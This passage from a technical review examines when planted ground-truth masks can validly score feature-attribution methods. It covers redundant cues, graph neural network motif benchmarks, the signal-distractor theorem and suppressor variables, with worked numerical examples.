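If a planted signal and a known rival are equally reliable and otherwise alike, networks will probably rely more on the one that is larger or has higher contrast. If they are equally visible but one requires a more complicated rule, networks will probably use the simpler one. A network may therefore use a matching colour instead of a planted shape, and almost any rival feature instead of a planted combination of symbols.

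A designer can test both properties at once by training one network on images where only the planted signal predicts the label and another on images where only the rival does, then comparing how quickly they learn. In Wolnitza and Dellen's data, this comparison would have shown a ninefold difference in training time and correctly predicted which cue the networks would ignore. The test works only for rivals the designer has thought of, so it would miss an unnoticed regularity in the background.

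When these properties conflict, it is harder to predict which feature the network will use. For example, one feature might be a large, complicated shape and the other a small patch of colour. None of these studies shows how much extra size makes up for a given amount of complexity. Hermann and colleagues' product rule covers only amplification and predictivity, in an idealised network.

How strongly a network will avoid the harder feature is also uncertain. On the same DSprites images, two architectures ignored shape completely, while ResNet20 made some use of it. It is also unclear how similar two features must be before networks start to vary in which one they use. A threefold difference in contrast was enough for avoidance in the linear example with small initial weights, but the threshold for a deep network is unknown. A designer whose planted signal is only slightly easier to learn than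 the competing feature therefore can't count on every network using it.

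## How a mask score fails when the model uses another feature

Suppose a designer plants an object A in every image and masks it, but an unmasked object B identifies the class just as well. The designer trains ten networks, which all reach the same accuracy. Six of them rely only on A, and the other four rely only on B. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

A perfectly faithful attribution method puts all its weight on A for the six networks that use A and all of it on B for the four that use B. The mask covers only A, so the share of weight inside it is 1 for six networks and 0 for four, and the method's mean score is 0.6. A second method puts all its weight on A for every network, perhaps because A is the larger object. It scores 1.0 even though it is wrong about the four networks that use B.

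| Method | Networks it describes correctly | Mean mask score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 10 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Always highlights A | 6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always splits its weight between A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column matters because papers often report a mean and standard deviation over several training seeds. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) does this with five seeds. In the example, a reader would see 0.60 ± 0.52 for the faithful method and 1.00 ± 0 for the method that always highlights A. The faithful method would look inaccurate and unstable, although all the variation comes from the networks.

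A designer who trains only one network has a 40% chance of giving the faithful method a score of 0. If avoidance were systematic, all ten networks would use B and the faithful method would score 0 every time.

### When the ranking of methods survives

Designers mostly use benchmarks to rank methods, and a ranking can be right even if the scores are too low. Let $r$ be the share of the model's reliance that falls inside the mask, and $u$ the share that an uninformative attribution puts there. A method that mixes truth and noise in the proportions $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ scores

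$$(1-\lambda)r + \lambda u = r - \lambda(r-u)$$

If $r > u$, the score falls as the noise increases, so more faithful methods rank higher. If $r = u$, every method gets the same score. If $r < u$, the ranking reverses and pure noise ranks first.

Averaged over the ten networks, $r$ is 0.6. Suppose A covers 10% of the image and the noise spreads evenly, so that $u$ is 0.1. The faithful method then scores 0.6, a method that is half noise scores 0.35, and pure noise scores 0.1. This order is correct, and it would still be correct if only two of the ten networks used A. But the gap between the best and worst methods is 0.5, compared with 0.9 if every network used A, so sampling error can more easily hide real differences. For each of the four networks that use B, $r$ is 0, so the ranking is reversed.

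Noise rarely spreads evenly. An attribution method that responds to strong outlines, for example, will highlight objects even if the network doesn't use them. If the method puts 80% of its weight on A, $u$ is 0.8 and the ranking reverses on average too.

The condition assumes that the score is linear in the attribution. The share of absolute attribution is linear if the true and noisy maps are both non-negative and have the same total, but cosine similarity and scores based on the order of the features are not. The condition also assumes that the faithful part of the map divides its weight in proportion to the model's reliance, which only makes sense if reliance can be split into shares.

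The most doubtful assumption is that every method has the same $u$. Take $r = 0.6$ and two methods, one with 20% noise and $u = 0.1$, the other with 50% noise and $u = 0.5$. The first scores 0.50 and the second 0.55. The less faithful method wins, even though $r$ exceeds both values of $u$. In general, method 1 outscores method 2 when

$$\lambda_1(r-u_1) < \lambda_2(r-u_2)$$

A correct mask only partly solves this problem. If $r = 1$, a noisy method whose noise happens to fall inside the mask can still beat a less noisy one, but no method can beat a perfectly faithful one, which scores 1. If $r$ is below 1, a method that always highlights the mask will beat the perfectly faithful method.

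### Planted motifs in graphs

Researchers who explain graph neural networks recognised this problem early. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's values using its neighbours' values, then classifies single nodes or the whole graph.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) traces the history of the benchmarks. GNNExplainer, the first explanation method designed specifically for graph neural networks, appeared in 2019 with a set of synthetic datasets. Its developers generated random graphs, planted a motif (a small fixed pattern of nodes and edges) in each, and scored explanations by how well they found the motif. Later explanation methods used the same datasets or close variants.

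The best-known motif is the house, whose five nodes and six edges form a square with a triangle on top. In the BA-Shapes dataset, a node's label depends on its position in a house or in the base graph. In BA-2Motifs, half the graphs contain a house and half contain a ring of five nodes, and the network classifies each graph by which of the two it contains. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a type of random graph that grows one node at a time, with new nodes more likely to link to nodes that already have many links.

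Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, criticised this way of testing explanations. By Chaszczewicz's account, they still prefer synthetic ground truth to the main alternative, which is to remove the explanation from the graph and see whether the model's output changes. If either of two motifs is enough for a class and a graph contains both, removing one doesn't change the output, so each would look unimportant. Removal also creates graphs unlike those in the training data. Faber and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks with a known ground truth that avoid four pitfalls.

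#### Redundant evidence

If a network can classify correctly from part of a motif, we should not expect an explanation method to find the whole motif. For example, a triangle or a square can identify the house motif as well as the full shape can.

In BA-2Motifs, a network that detects only triangles would classify every graph correctly. *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) reports that the average number of links per node is exactly 2 in every ring graph and 2.08 in every house graph. An average of 2 means that a graph has as many edges as nodes, and a connected graph of this kind contains exactly one closed loop. In a ring graph, that loop is the planted ring. The base graph has no loops of its own, so any triangle or square must belong to a house.

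Something similar can happen with the node labels in BA-Shapes. The node at the top of the roof is only in the triangle, and the two nodes at the bottom are only in the square. A network could recognise each node by that smaller shape, provided the base graph seldom contains the same arrangement.

A faithful explanation can score well below 1 when the network uses only part of the motif. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) tests explanations on a version of BA-2Motifs whose mask contains all five motif nodes. It compares the mask with an explanation's five highest-scoring nodes using the Jaccard index, the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either. If a network uses only the house's triangle, a faithful explanation's top five will include the three triangle nodes. If the other two are background nodes, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. For a network that uses only the square, it would be 4/6,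 or 0.67. A method that always marks the whole house would score 1 for both networks.

Researchers disagree on the correct answer for this dataset. *QGShap* (2025) points out that a house is a ring of five nodes with one extra edge, and tests whether explanations find that edge. The other five edges occur in both classes, so on this view most of the usual mask marks edges that the two classes share.

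#### Bias terms

A network can learn to predict "ring" by default and "house" only when it finds evidence of a house. The ring then plays no part in the prediction, so a faithful explanation of a ring graph has no motif to highlight. But the mask marks all five nodes of the ring as relevant, so a faithful method would lose points on the ring graphs, which make up half the dataset.

#### Trivial explanations

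Some masks are easy to find without looking at the model. Faber and colleagues give the example of an explanation that selects a node's nearest neighbours. Another of their examples uses personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the node being explained would visit them. Neither explanation contains information about the model, so its score estimates $u$.

On the early synthetic datasets, this estimate is high. According to Chaszczewicz, simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat the more sophisticated methods in the *GraphFramEx* (2022) experiments. If the noise in those methods fell inside the mask as often as PageRank does, a method that is at all faithful could score below PageRank only if $r < u$, and the ranking would then be backwards. But the methods may also have lost because their noise falls inside the mask less often than PageRank does,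 and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

#### Weak or misaligned models

If a network performs badly, an explanation's poor match with the mask may be due to the network. An accurate network can also lead to a poor match if its architecture requires it to process parts of the graph outside the motif, because a faithful explanation will then include those parts.

A designer can detect a weak model by measuring its accuracy, but the other pitfalls can all occur in a network that classifies every graph correctly.

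### Faber and colleagues' three datasets

Faber and colleagues built three datasets to avoid these pitfalls. Two of them require the network to use specific evidence. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes the first, Negative Evidence, as a random graph with 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and 1,980 white ones. The network must decide whether each white node has more red or blue neighbours. For a node with three red neighbours and two blue ones, the red neighbours support the answer "red", the blue ones count against it, and any white ones are irrelevant. A network that ignored one colour would often be wrong, since the same number of red neighbours can be a majority for one node and a minority for another.

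In the Infection dataset, some nodes in a directed graph are infected, and the network predicts how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one. The ground truth is the shortest path between the two. If two paths are equally short, a network could get the distance right by following either, so Faber and colleagues advise scoring only nodes with a single shortest path. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) does this, which leaves 1,057 of 5,000 nodes for its two-layer network.

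The third dataset is Community. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* repeats each experiment 10 times by default, so the results depend less on a single network.

*GraphFramEx* lists the methods they tested as plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, on networks with accuracies from 0.81 to 1.00. Chaszczewicz reports that the two methods designed for graphs did poorly on the three new datasets, and that the gradient-based ones gave mixed results. No method did well on all three datasets.

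Later work supports the view that the method caused at least one of these failures. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reran the Negative Evidence experiment and found that GNNExplainer can't distinguish evidence against a class from irrelevant evidence. Explaining the opposite class solves the problem when there are only two classes, because evidence against one is evidence for the other. The paper also found that plain edge gradients recover the ground truth on this task. A mask score is useful in a case like this because a method's low score reveals a real defect in it.

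Papers still use the older type of benchmark. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* counts the nodes of the planted motifs as correct and all other nodes as incorrect. It calls what it measures "plausibility", which does not imply faithfulness. *B-cos GNNs* makes a stronger claim for its datasets, which it built to evaluate "explanation fidelity" against a strictly defined rationale. But *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for graph explanations, acknowledges that it is not always clear whether a model used the ground truth to make its decision.

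### Why high accuracy does not rescue the mask

In the ten-network example, every network is equally accurate, so filtering by accuracy removes none of them. Suppose a designer believes there is a 60% chance that a network uses A, then finds that it is 100% accurate. Networks that use A and networks that use B are equally likely to pass this test, so the probability remains

$$\frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1} = 0.6$$

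A larger test set does not change this if it comes from the same generator, because B predicts the label there too.

Fontanesi and colleagues found what appears to be a real case. They trained three types of graph network on four synthetic datasets, including BA-2Motifs. Two types, GIN and GC, are convolutional networks that pass the graph through a series of different layers. The third, GESN, applies one layer repeatedly and leaves its weights at their random initial values. The best network of each type was 100% accurate on the training, validation and test data of every dataset.

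The explanations nevertheless matched the official masks to very different degrees. Fontanesi and colleagues looked for another rule that would solve the tasks and found that the average number of links per node is enough on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | What the network has to distinguish | Average links per node, class 0 | Average links per node, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | No motif or a 3-by-3 grid | 1.87 to 1.93 | 2.20 to 2.40 |
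| BA-2Motifs | Ring or house | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | Either a grid or a house, or both | 2.06 to 2.30 | 2.34 to 2.50 |
| HouseColors | Blue house or green house | 2.03 to 2.35 | 2.03 to 2.35 |

They made a second mask for the first three datasets, which marks the nodes with more than three links because these raise the average. They then scored the same explanations against both masks using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen node inside the mask gets a higher attribution than one outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The results below use class activation maps as the attribution method.

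| Dataset | Mask | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | Official | 0.806 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| BA2grid | Nodes with many links | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.731 |
| BA-2Motifs | Official | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| BA-2Motifs | Nodes with many links | 1.000 | 0.812 | 0.965 |
| GridHouse | Official | 0.696 | 0.903 | 0.953 |
| GridHouse | Nodes with many links | 1.000 | 0.847 | 0.900 |

On all three datasets, the explanations for GESN match the second mask perfectly. Someone with only the official mask would have concluded that class activation maps work less well on GESN than on the other networks. The scores of 0.70 to 0.81 against the official mask would not have seemed suspicious, since they are well above chance. They are probably that high because every motif node has at least two links, while many background nodes have only one, so ranking nodes by number of links puts the motif fairly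 near the top.

This evidence is somewhat circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues infer which rule a network uses from attribution maps, and the benchmark is supposed to test the accuracy of such maps. For GESN, the inference is fairly strong because Integrated Gradients gives almost the same result, with scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.987 on the second mask. For GIN on BA2grid, the two methods disagree. Class activation maps fit the official mask better, but Integrated Gradients fits the second mask better, scoring 1.0 on it and 0.863 on the official mask.

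They also set aside GNNExplainer as unreliable because its scores on the official masks were mostly close to those of random explanations. They may well be right, but a low score against the official mask is weak evidence of unreliability if the network uses a different rule. They do not report GNNExplainer's scores on the second mask.

A direct test would be to add one edge between two distant background nodes in a ring graph from BA-2Motifs. This raises the average number of connections per node to 2.08 without creating a triangle or a square. A network that uses this average should then predict "house", while a network that detects either shape should not.

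In HouseColors, accuracy can rule out reliance on the average number of links. This average has the same range in both classes, so a network that relied on it could not reach an accuracy of 1. All three networks reached 1, and their explanations from both Integrated Gradients and class activation maps scored at least 0.947 against the official mask.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) tests an explanation by removing the edges it marks as important, retraining the network and measuring how informative those edges were. It treats the official mask as another explanation method, called Truth, and compares it with real methods, random scores and the inverted mask. In the ten-network example, removing A and retraining would give an equally accurate network that uses B. The designer would learn that the task doesn't require A. But the result would be the same whether the original network used A or B, so it could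 not show which mask was right for that network.

#### Evidence that the rankings often agree

Mask scores can still rank methods well on average. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared them with a score that measures whether removing an explanation changes the model's prediction and whether the explanation alone preserves it. The two scores ranked explanation methods similarly on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles (a dataset with rings of six nodes attached to a tree) and a set of molecules.

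*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* found that rankings of eight methods by mask match and by faithfulness partly agreed. SubgraphX, which searches for an important connected part of the graph, had the best average match with the masks and the lowest average unfaithfulness. Grad-CAM came second on the masks, and plain gradients came second on faithfulness.

The condition $r > u$ would predict these results for networks that rely mostly on the motif. The results also have the weakness that Faber and colleagues identified in removal tests, since the model-based scores come from graphs with parts missing. Even with agreement on average, the ranking could be reversed for a particular network.

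### Accepting any of several masks

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* also offers a remedy for redundant evidence. Its software library, GraphXAI, lets a designer specify several valid masks for the same input and scores an explanation against whichever one it matches best. If $\zeta$ is the set of valid masks and $M^p$ is the explanation, the score is

$$\text{GEA}(\zeta, M^p) = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \text{JAC}(M^g, M^p)$$

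where JAC is the Jaccard index. Its example is MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause genetic mutations. A carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group attached is a valid reason to classify a molecule as mutagenic. If a molecule contains both, an explanation that highlights either one can get full marks.

In the ten-network example, the designer would list A and B as separate masks. The faithful method would then score 1.0 instead of 0.6, because its explanation always matches one of them. But the method that always highlights A would still score 1.0, so the scores wouldn't distinguish the faithful method from one that is wrong about four of the ten networks. A method that highlights B for the networks that use A, and A for those that use B, would also score 1.0.

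If the network uses both A and B and they are the same size, a faithful explanation covers both and has a Jaccard index of 0.5 with each mask, while an explanation that covers only one object scores 1 against that object's mask. The designer can fix this by adding a third mask that combines A and B. With more redundant features, each combination needs its own mask, which means 7 masks for three features and 1,023 for ten.

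Each added mask also makes it easier to score well by chance. Suppose an image has ten regions of equal size and a method picks one at random. The method gets full marks 10% of the time if only one region is a valid mask, and 50% of the time if five are.

The list must also be complete. If it omits a rule that the network uses, a faithful explanation gets a low score, just as it would with a single mask. Fontanesi and colleagues found the rule based on the average number of links only after noticing that scores differed between networks. A designer who listed the house, the triangle and the square for BA-2Motifs would still have missed that rule.

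GraphXAI's own synthetic datasets use graphs designed to have only one valid explanation. Their generator, ShapeGGen, labels each node by the number of motifs in its immediate neighbourhood. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* presents the resulting masks as free of the redundancy that Faber and colleagues described.

However, ShapeGGen also gives each node features, some of which it generates from the label. In the standard dataset, 4 of the 11 features are informative. These features have a separate mask from the motifs, but the features and the motifs both predict the same label. A network could therefore get some of its accuracy from the features and rely less on the motifs, while the node mask would stay the same. A network is certain to be using the graph's structure only if it is more accurate than the features alone allow.

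## When the generating process does fix the right attribution

In some datasets, an accurate model has to use every feature in the mask and gains nothing from any other feature. The generating process then determines the right attribution. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) sets out conditions under which this happens.

### Signal and distractor

Bhalla and colleagues divide each input $x$ into a signal, which carries the information about the label $y$, and a distractor, which carries none. The mask $m(x)$ has a 1 for every signal feature and a 0 for every distractor feature. It is the smallest mask that satisfies two conditions:

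$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x \odot m(x)), \qquad p(y \mid x \odot (1 - m(x))) = p(y)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature, so $x \odot m(x)$ keeps the signal and blanks out the rest. The first condition is that the signal alone predicts the label as well as the whole input does, and the second is that the distractor alone doesn't help predict it. In photographs of cows and camels, the animal belongs to the signal and the sky to the distractor. If camels stand on sand more often than cows do, the sand belongs to the signal too.

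Suppose objects A and B each identify the class. A mask of A alone satisfies the first condition but not the second, because B is part of the distractor and still predicts the label. The smallest mask that satisfies both conditions contains A and B. Bhalla and colleagues call a signal non-redundant if the smallest mask is the same with or without the second condition. The signal here is redundant, because without the second condition the smallest mask contains only one object.

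The attribution in their theorem is also a mask. It is the smallest set of features that preserves the model's output when random draws $q$ from a distribution $Q$ replace all the others:

$$\min_{m'} \|m'\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\,\|f(m' \odot x + (1-m') \odot q) - f(x)\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

Here $\|m'\|_0$ is the number of features kept and ε is the change in output allowed. $Q$ could simply be a uniform grey.

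According to Theorem 1, this attribution recovers the signal mask under three conditions:

- The signal is non-redundant.
- The model is Bayes-optimal, which means that it outputs the true probability of each class given the input.
- The model is robust to the replacement, in the sense that no other choice of $Q$ would give smaller masks on average.

The proof starts by replacing the distractor of one image with the distractor of another. The new image is still an ordinary one, so a Bayes-optimal model gives the right probabilities for it. The model's output stays the same as long as the kept features carry all the information about the label, so the attribution is the smallest mask that satisfies the first condition. If the signal is non-redundant, that mask is the signal mask. Robustness extends the result to artificial replacements such as grey. The paper's supplement restates the theorem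 without the non-redundancy condition, but the proof depends on it.

The theorem also needs a restriction that Bhalla and colleagues do not state. Suppose the replacement values all come from one photograph of a cow. The model would then still predict "cow" if every pixel of another cow photograph were replaced, so the smallest mask for that photograph would be empty. Under the definition of robustness, this replacement is better than grey because it gives smaller masks. To exclude such cases, the replacement must not favour any class.

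### What happens without each condition

A small example shows what each condition contributes. Every feature is 1 or −1, the two classes (also 1 and −1) are equally common, and erasing a feature sets it to 0. Feature A equals the label, and feature C is a coin toss. The model outputs $(1+A)/2$ as the probability of class 1. Erasing C changes nothing, while erasing A moves the output to 0.5, so erasure correctly attributes the output to A.

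| Case | Signal mask | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | A | A |
| Redundant signal: B is a copy of A | A and B | A for a model that reads A, B for a model that reads B |
| Not Bayes-optimal: the model ignores a second, noisy clue B | A and B | A |
| Not robust: the model outputs 0.5 whenever C is 0 | A | A and C |

In the redundant case, both attributions are faithful and neither matches the mask.

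For the third case, suppose that A matches the label 90% of the time and B, independently, 80% of the time. If both are 1, the true probability of class 1 is 0.97. If A is 1 and B is −1, it is 0.69. A model that ignores B outputs 0.9 in both cases, and its attribution leaves B out. Bhalla and colleagues expect high-performing models to be sensitive to all the discriminative parts of the input. But this model and the Bayes-optimal one are both right 90% of the time, because B is never strong enough evidence to change the class predicted from A. To tell the models apart, a designer would have to compare their probabilities, for instance by average log loss, which is 0.33 for the model that ignores B and 0.25 for the optimal one.

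In the last case, the model is perfect on real data, where C is never 0. Erasing C by setting it to 0 creates an input unlike any in training, and the model's error on that input makes C look important.

Noise can make a signal non-redundant. Without noise, a single pixel of the T would identify the class in the T-and-L images of Clark and colleagues. In their white-noise version, every pixel has its own independent noise, so each pixel of the two shapes adds a little evidence. The best classifier weights each pixel in proportion to the difference between the class averages at that pixel. This difference is zero outside the shapes, so the classifier uses exactly the pixels in the mask. But when there are hundreds of these pixels, each may add so little that a trained network can ignore many of them while losing almost no accuracy.

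### A mask that is right for a different reason

Bhalla and colleagues use the theorem to motivate DiET, a method that fine-tunes a trained network to be robust. It alternates between shrinking the masks and training the network to give the same output when a plain colour such as grey replaces everything outside them. In one test, they added a barely perceptible patch of noise to every normal image in a set of chest X-rays and trained a network to distinguish normal images from those showing pneumonia. They then used the Jaccard index to compare the pixels in the patch with an equal number of each method's top-scoring pixels. DiET scored 0.82, FullGrad (a gradient-based method) 0.53 and Grad-CAM 0.00.

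This mask does not fit their own definition. Pneumonia is visible in the lungs, so the rest of the X-ray also predicts the label and can't be a distractor. The signal is redundant, so the theorem does not apply.

The mask is nevertheless a good one for this network. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the patch to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which shows that the network relied on the patch and not on the visible disease. Grad-CAM's score therefore reflects a real failure. They report no such check for their other masked dataset, handwritten digits on cluttered backgrounds. DiET scored only 0.46 there, which may be partly because the network recognises digits from a few strokes.

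DiET's own scores describe the fine-tuned network. On the X-rays, that network's predictions always match the original network's, but when features are redundant, matching predictions don't show that the two networks rely on the same features.

### A feature that helps without predicting the label

Redundancy lets a model skip a feature inside the mask. The opposite mismatch occurs when a model has to use a feature outside it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example with two features:

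$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad y = z$$

The label $z$ is 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is noise independent of it. A linear model with weights (1, −1) computes $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so it is always right. The suppressor $x_2$ is pure noise, so by itself it predicts the label no better than a coin toss.

If $\eta$ is normally distributed with variance 1, a model that uses only $x_1$ is right 84% of the time. The model with both features is right 100% of the time, and scrambling $x_2$ reduces its accuracy to 76%. Any model with perfect accuracy must therefore rely on $x_2$, and a faithful attribution must assign importance to it.

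Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose $G$ for diabetes ($Y = 1$), but the patient has eaten breakfast with a carbohydrate content of $C$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

Suppose the reading is 127. After a breakfast of 100, a healthy patient would average 125 and a diabetic one 165, so this patient is probably healthy. After a breakfast of 10, the averages would be 89 and 129, so the patient probably has diabetes. A good model has to use the breakfast value, even though one breakfast is unrelated to whether someone is diabetic.

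| | Redundant feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict the label by itself? | Yes | No |
| Can a model do equally well without it? | Yes | No |
| Is it in a mask of features associated with the label? | Yes | No |
| What does a faithful attribution seem to get wrong? | It may omit part of the mask | It highlights something outside the mask |

Retraining can change whether a network uses a redundant feature, but every sufficiently accurate network uses the suppressor. A designer who sees the same attribution outside the mask for all of these networks might blame the attribution method.

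Whether the suppressor belongs in the mask depends on the definition. It does under the signal-distractor decomposition, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together predict the label better than $x_1$ alone. Bhalla and colleagues write in their introduction that a feature without information about the label can't be used to predict it. Their formal definition is better, because it also counts information that a feature provides only in combination with others.

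### Importance as association with the label

Haufe, Wilming and their co-workers draw the opposite conclusion and keep suppressors out of the mask. In Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, the features that an explanation may call important are those with a statistical association with the label:

$$\mathcal{F}^+_{\text{dep}} = \{d \mid X_d \not\perp Y\}$$

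The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". This set depends only on the data, so a designer can build a dataset in which it is known, and anyone can estimate it with a statistical test.

Their main reason is how people read explanations. If a heatmap for a disease classifier highlights a brain region, researchers will discuss the region as a correlate or cause of the disease. Suppose a blood marker has different normal levels in men and women, and a model uses sex to correct for this. A doctor who sees that sex is important to the model may think it affects the risk of disease. Another doctor, who knows that it doesn't, may wrongly reject a good model.

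*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to what people use attributions for. A suppressor would mislead a scientist looking for new risk factors. It would also mislead a doctor looking for something to treat, because changing a suppressor changes the model's output but not the patient's condition. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, the attribution doesn't show whether the model treats sex as evidence of ability or uses it to remove sex-related differences from another measurement. Haufe and colleagues therefore regard association with the label as necessary but not sufficient for importance.

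Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use a feature. In another of their examples, $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and the model adds the two features to recover $Y$. If $X_2$ rises in the world, $X_1$ falls by the same amount, so the output is independent of $X_2$ even though $X_2$ has a weight of 1. They consider faithfulness tests that alter $X_2$ alone misleading because these tests break the link between the two features.

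But the other sense of "use" also matters. If patients started to under-report their breakfasts, the diabetes model would make more mistakes, and an attribution that gave breakfast a score of zero would not reveal this risk.

#### Features that matter only together

A requirement that each feature be associated with the label on its own is known to miss features that are informative only together. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin tosses with values 1 and −1, and let the label be $Y = X_1X_2$. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe make this point with a similar example, although they print the values as 0 and 1, and with those values each feature is associated with the label.

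The gap affects one of the *XAI-TRIS* datasets, in which every image contains both a T and an L. In class 0, the shapes are either both added to the background or both subtracted from it, and in class 1 one is added and the other subtracted. Each shape is added half the time in either class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues say that their mask agrees with the association definition here, but it does not for single pixels. The mask depends on their additional rule that a feature also counts if the construction of the data ties it to the label.

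Martin and Haufe propose a remedy based on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over different sets of known features. Ordinary Shapley values give breakfast a negative score, as if carbohydrates protected against diabetes, because they compare patients with the same glucose reading. The new version measures how breakfast would relate to diabetes if someone set the glucose level from outside. The two would then be unrelated, so breakfast scores zero. The method can still credit features that act only together, but it requires knowing which variables cause which. It is defined using the label rather than a trained model's output, so it describes the data even more purely than a mask does.

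### The linear benchmark

To see which methods credit suppressors, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 by 8 pixels by adding three components:

$$x = \lambda_1\,a\,y + \lambda_2\,d\,\rho + \lambda_3\,\eta$$

The signal pattern $a$ has one blob in the upper left and another in the lower left, and its sign depends on the label. The distractor pattern $d$ has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength $\rho$ is random. The last component is noise correlated between pixels. The mask contains the pixels of the signal pattern, so any attribution to the upper right counts as a false positive. But a good classifier should use the upper right blob to estimate how much of the distractor to subtract from the upper left.

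They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength, the classifiers were nearly perfect. Wilming and colleagues measured the match with the mask by AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) and found large differences:

- The linear activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score. All four take account of correlations in the training data.
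- SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation had moderate scores.
- LIME, permutation importance and empirical model reliance levelled off at about 0.6.

The last of these is Fisher and colleagues' measure of how much a model relies on a feature. It gave the distractor-only corner more importance than the signal-only corner, which is wrong about the data but may accurately describe how the classifiers work. The classifiers' weights also highlighted the upper right corner and scored below the four best methods. A linear model is defined by its weights, so their low score can't be a failure of faithfulness.

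In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues explain these results with exact formulas for two features with correlated noise. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both main versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. These scores can be large. If the noise in $x_1$ is three times as large as that in $x_2$ and the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.9, the best classifier gives the suppressor 2.7 times the weight of the informative feature.

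The activation pattern avoids this because it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the minimal example, the output is $z$ and $x_2$ is $\eta$, so their covariance is zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models by applying a similar correction to a local linear approximation such as LIME's. It reports that this produces fewer false positives than other methods on *XAI-TRIS*.

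### True to the model or true to the data

The main reply to this position is that such a benchmark tests what we can learn about the world from an explanation, while a user may want to know about the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that both aims are legitimate and that the choice depends on the application. It compares the two ways of filling in absent features for Shapley values: independently of the known features (interventional) or with values that fit them (observational).

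One test used a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational version still gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs. This is false as a description of the model, but it could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its makers left out.

Two further experiments illustrate when each version is useful:

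- For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster.
- For gene data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40.

The loan result is almost mathematically certain, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in output when that feature is set to its average. The gene result is more informative, because the model used correlated genes in place of some of the true causes, and a faithful attribution would have left those causes out too.

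Being true to the data in this sense does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues, since observational Shapley values also credit suppressors. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) takes the data-centred approach further by estimating importance from the data and a model's predictions, without access to the model. It can't test how the model responds to a changed input, so it can be true only to the data.

Haufe and colleagues now accept part of the reply. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors, while a doctor worried about spurious cues needs to know how each feature relates to the disease. They write that no single explanation can answer both questions. They still maintain that attributions need information about the data for most purposes people have in mind.

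Sometimes a method appears to meet neither standard. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The AUROC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was uninformative, so they clearly used it. But for all five attribution methods, the version used for training explained at most 3% of the variation in how much importance the watermarked area received. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45%.

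A network that never saw a watermark in training might still react to one, so some of this attribution could be faithful. It is harder to explain why the attribution was hardly any higher for the networks that had learned to use the watermark.

### What the definition implies for redundant features

If A and B both predict the label, both are associated with it, so the data-centred definition puts both in the mask. A designer who planted A and overlooked B has therefore made a mistake by this definition too.

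The corrected mask, like a list of several valid masks, can't show which object a particular network uses. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their set is a superset of what any one model uses.

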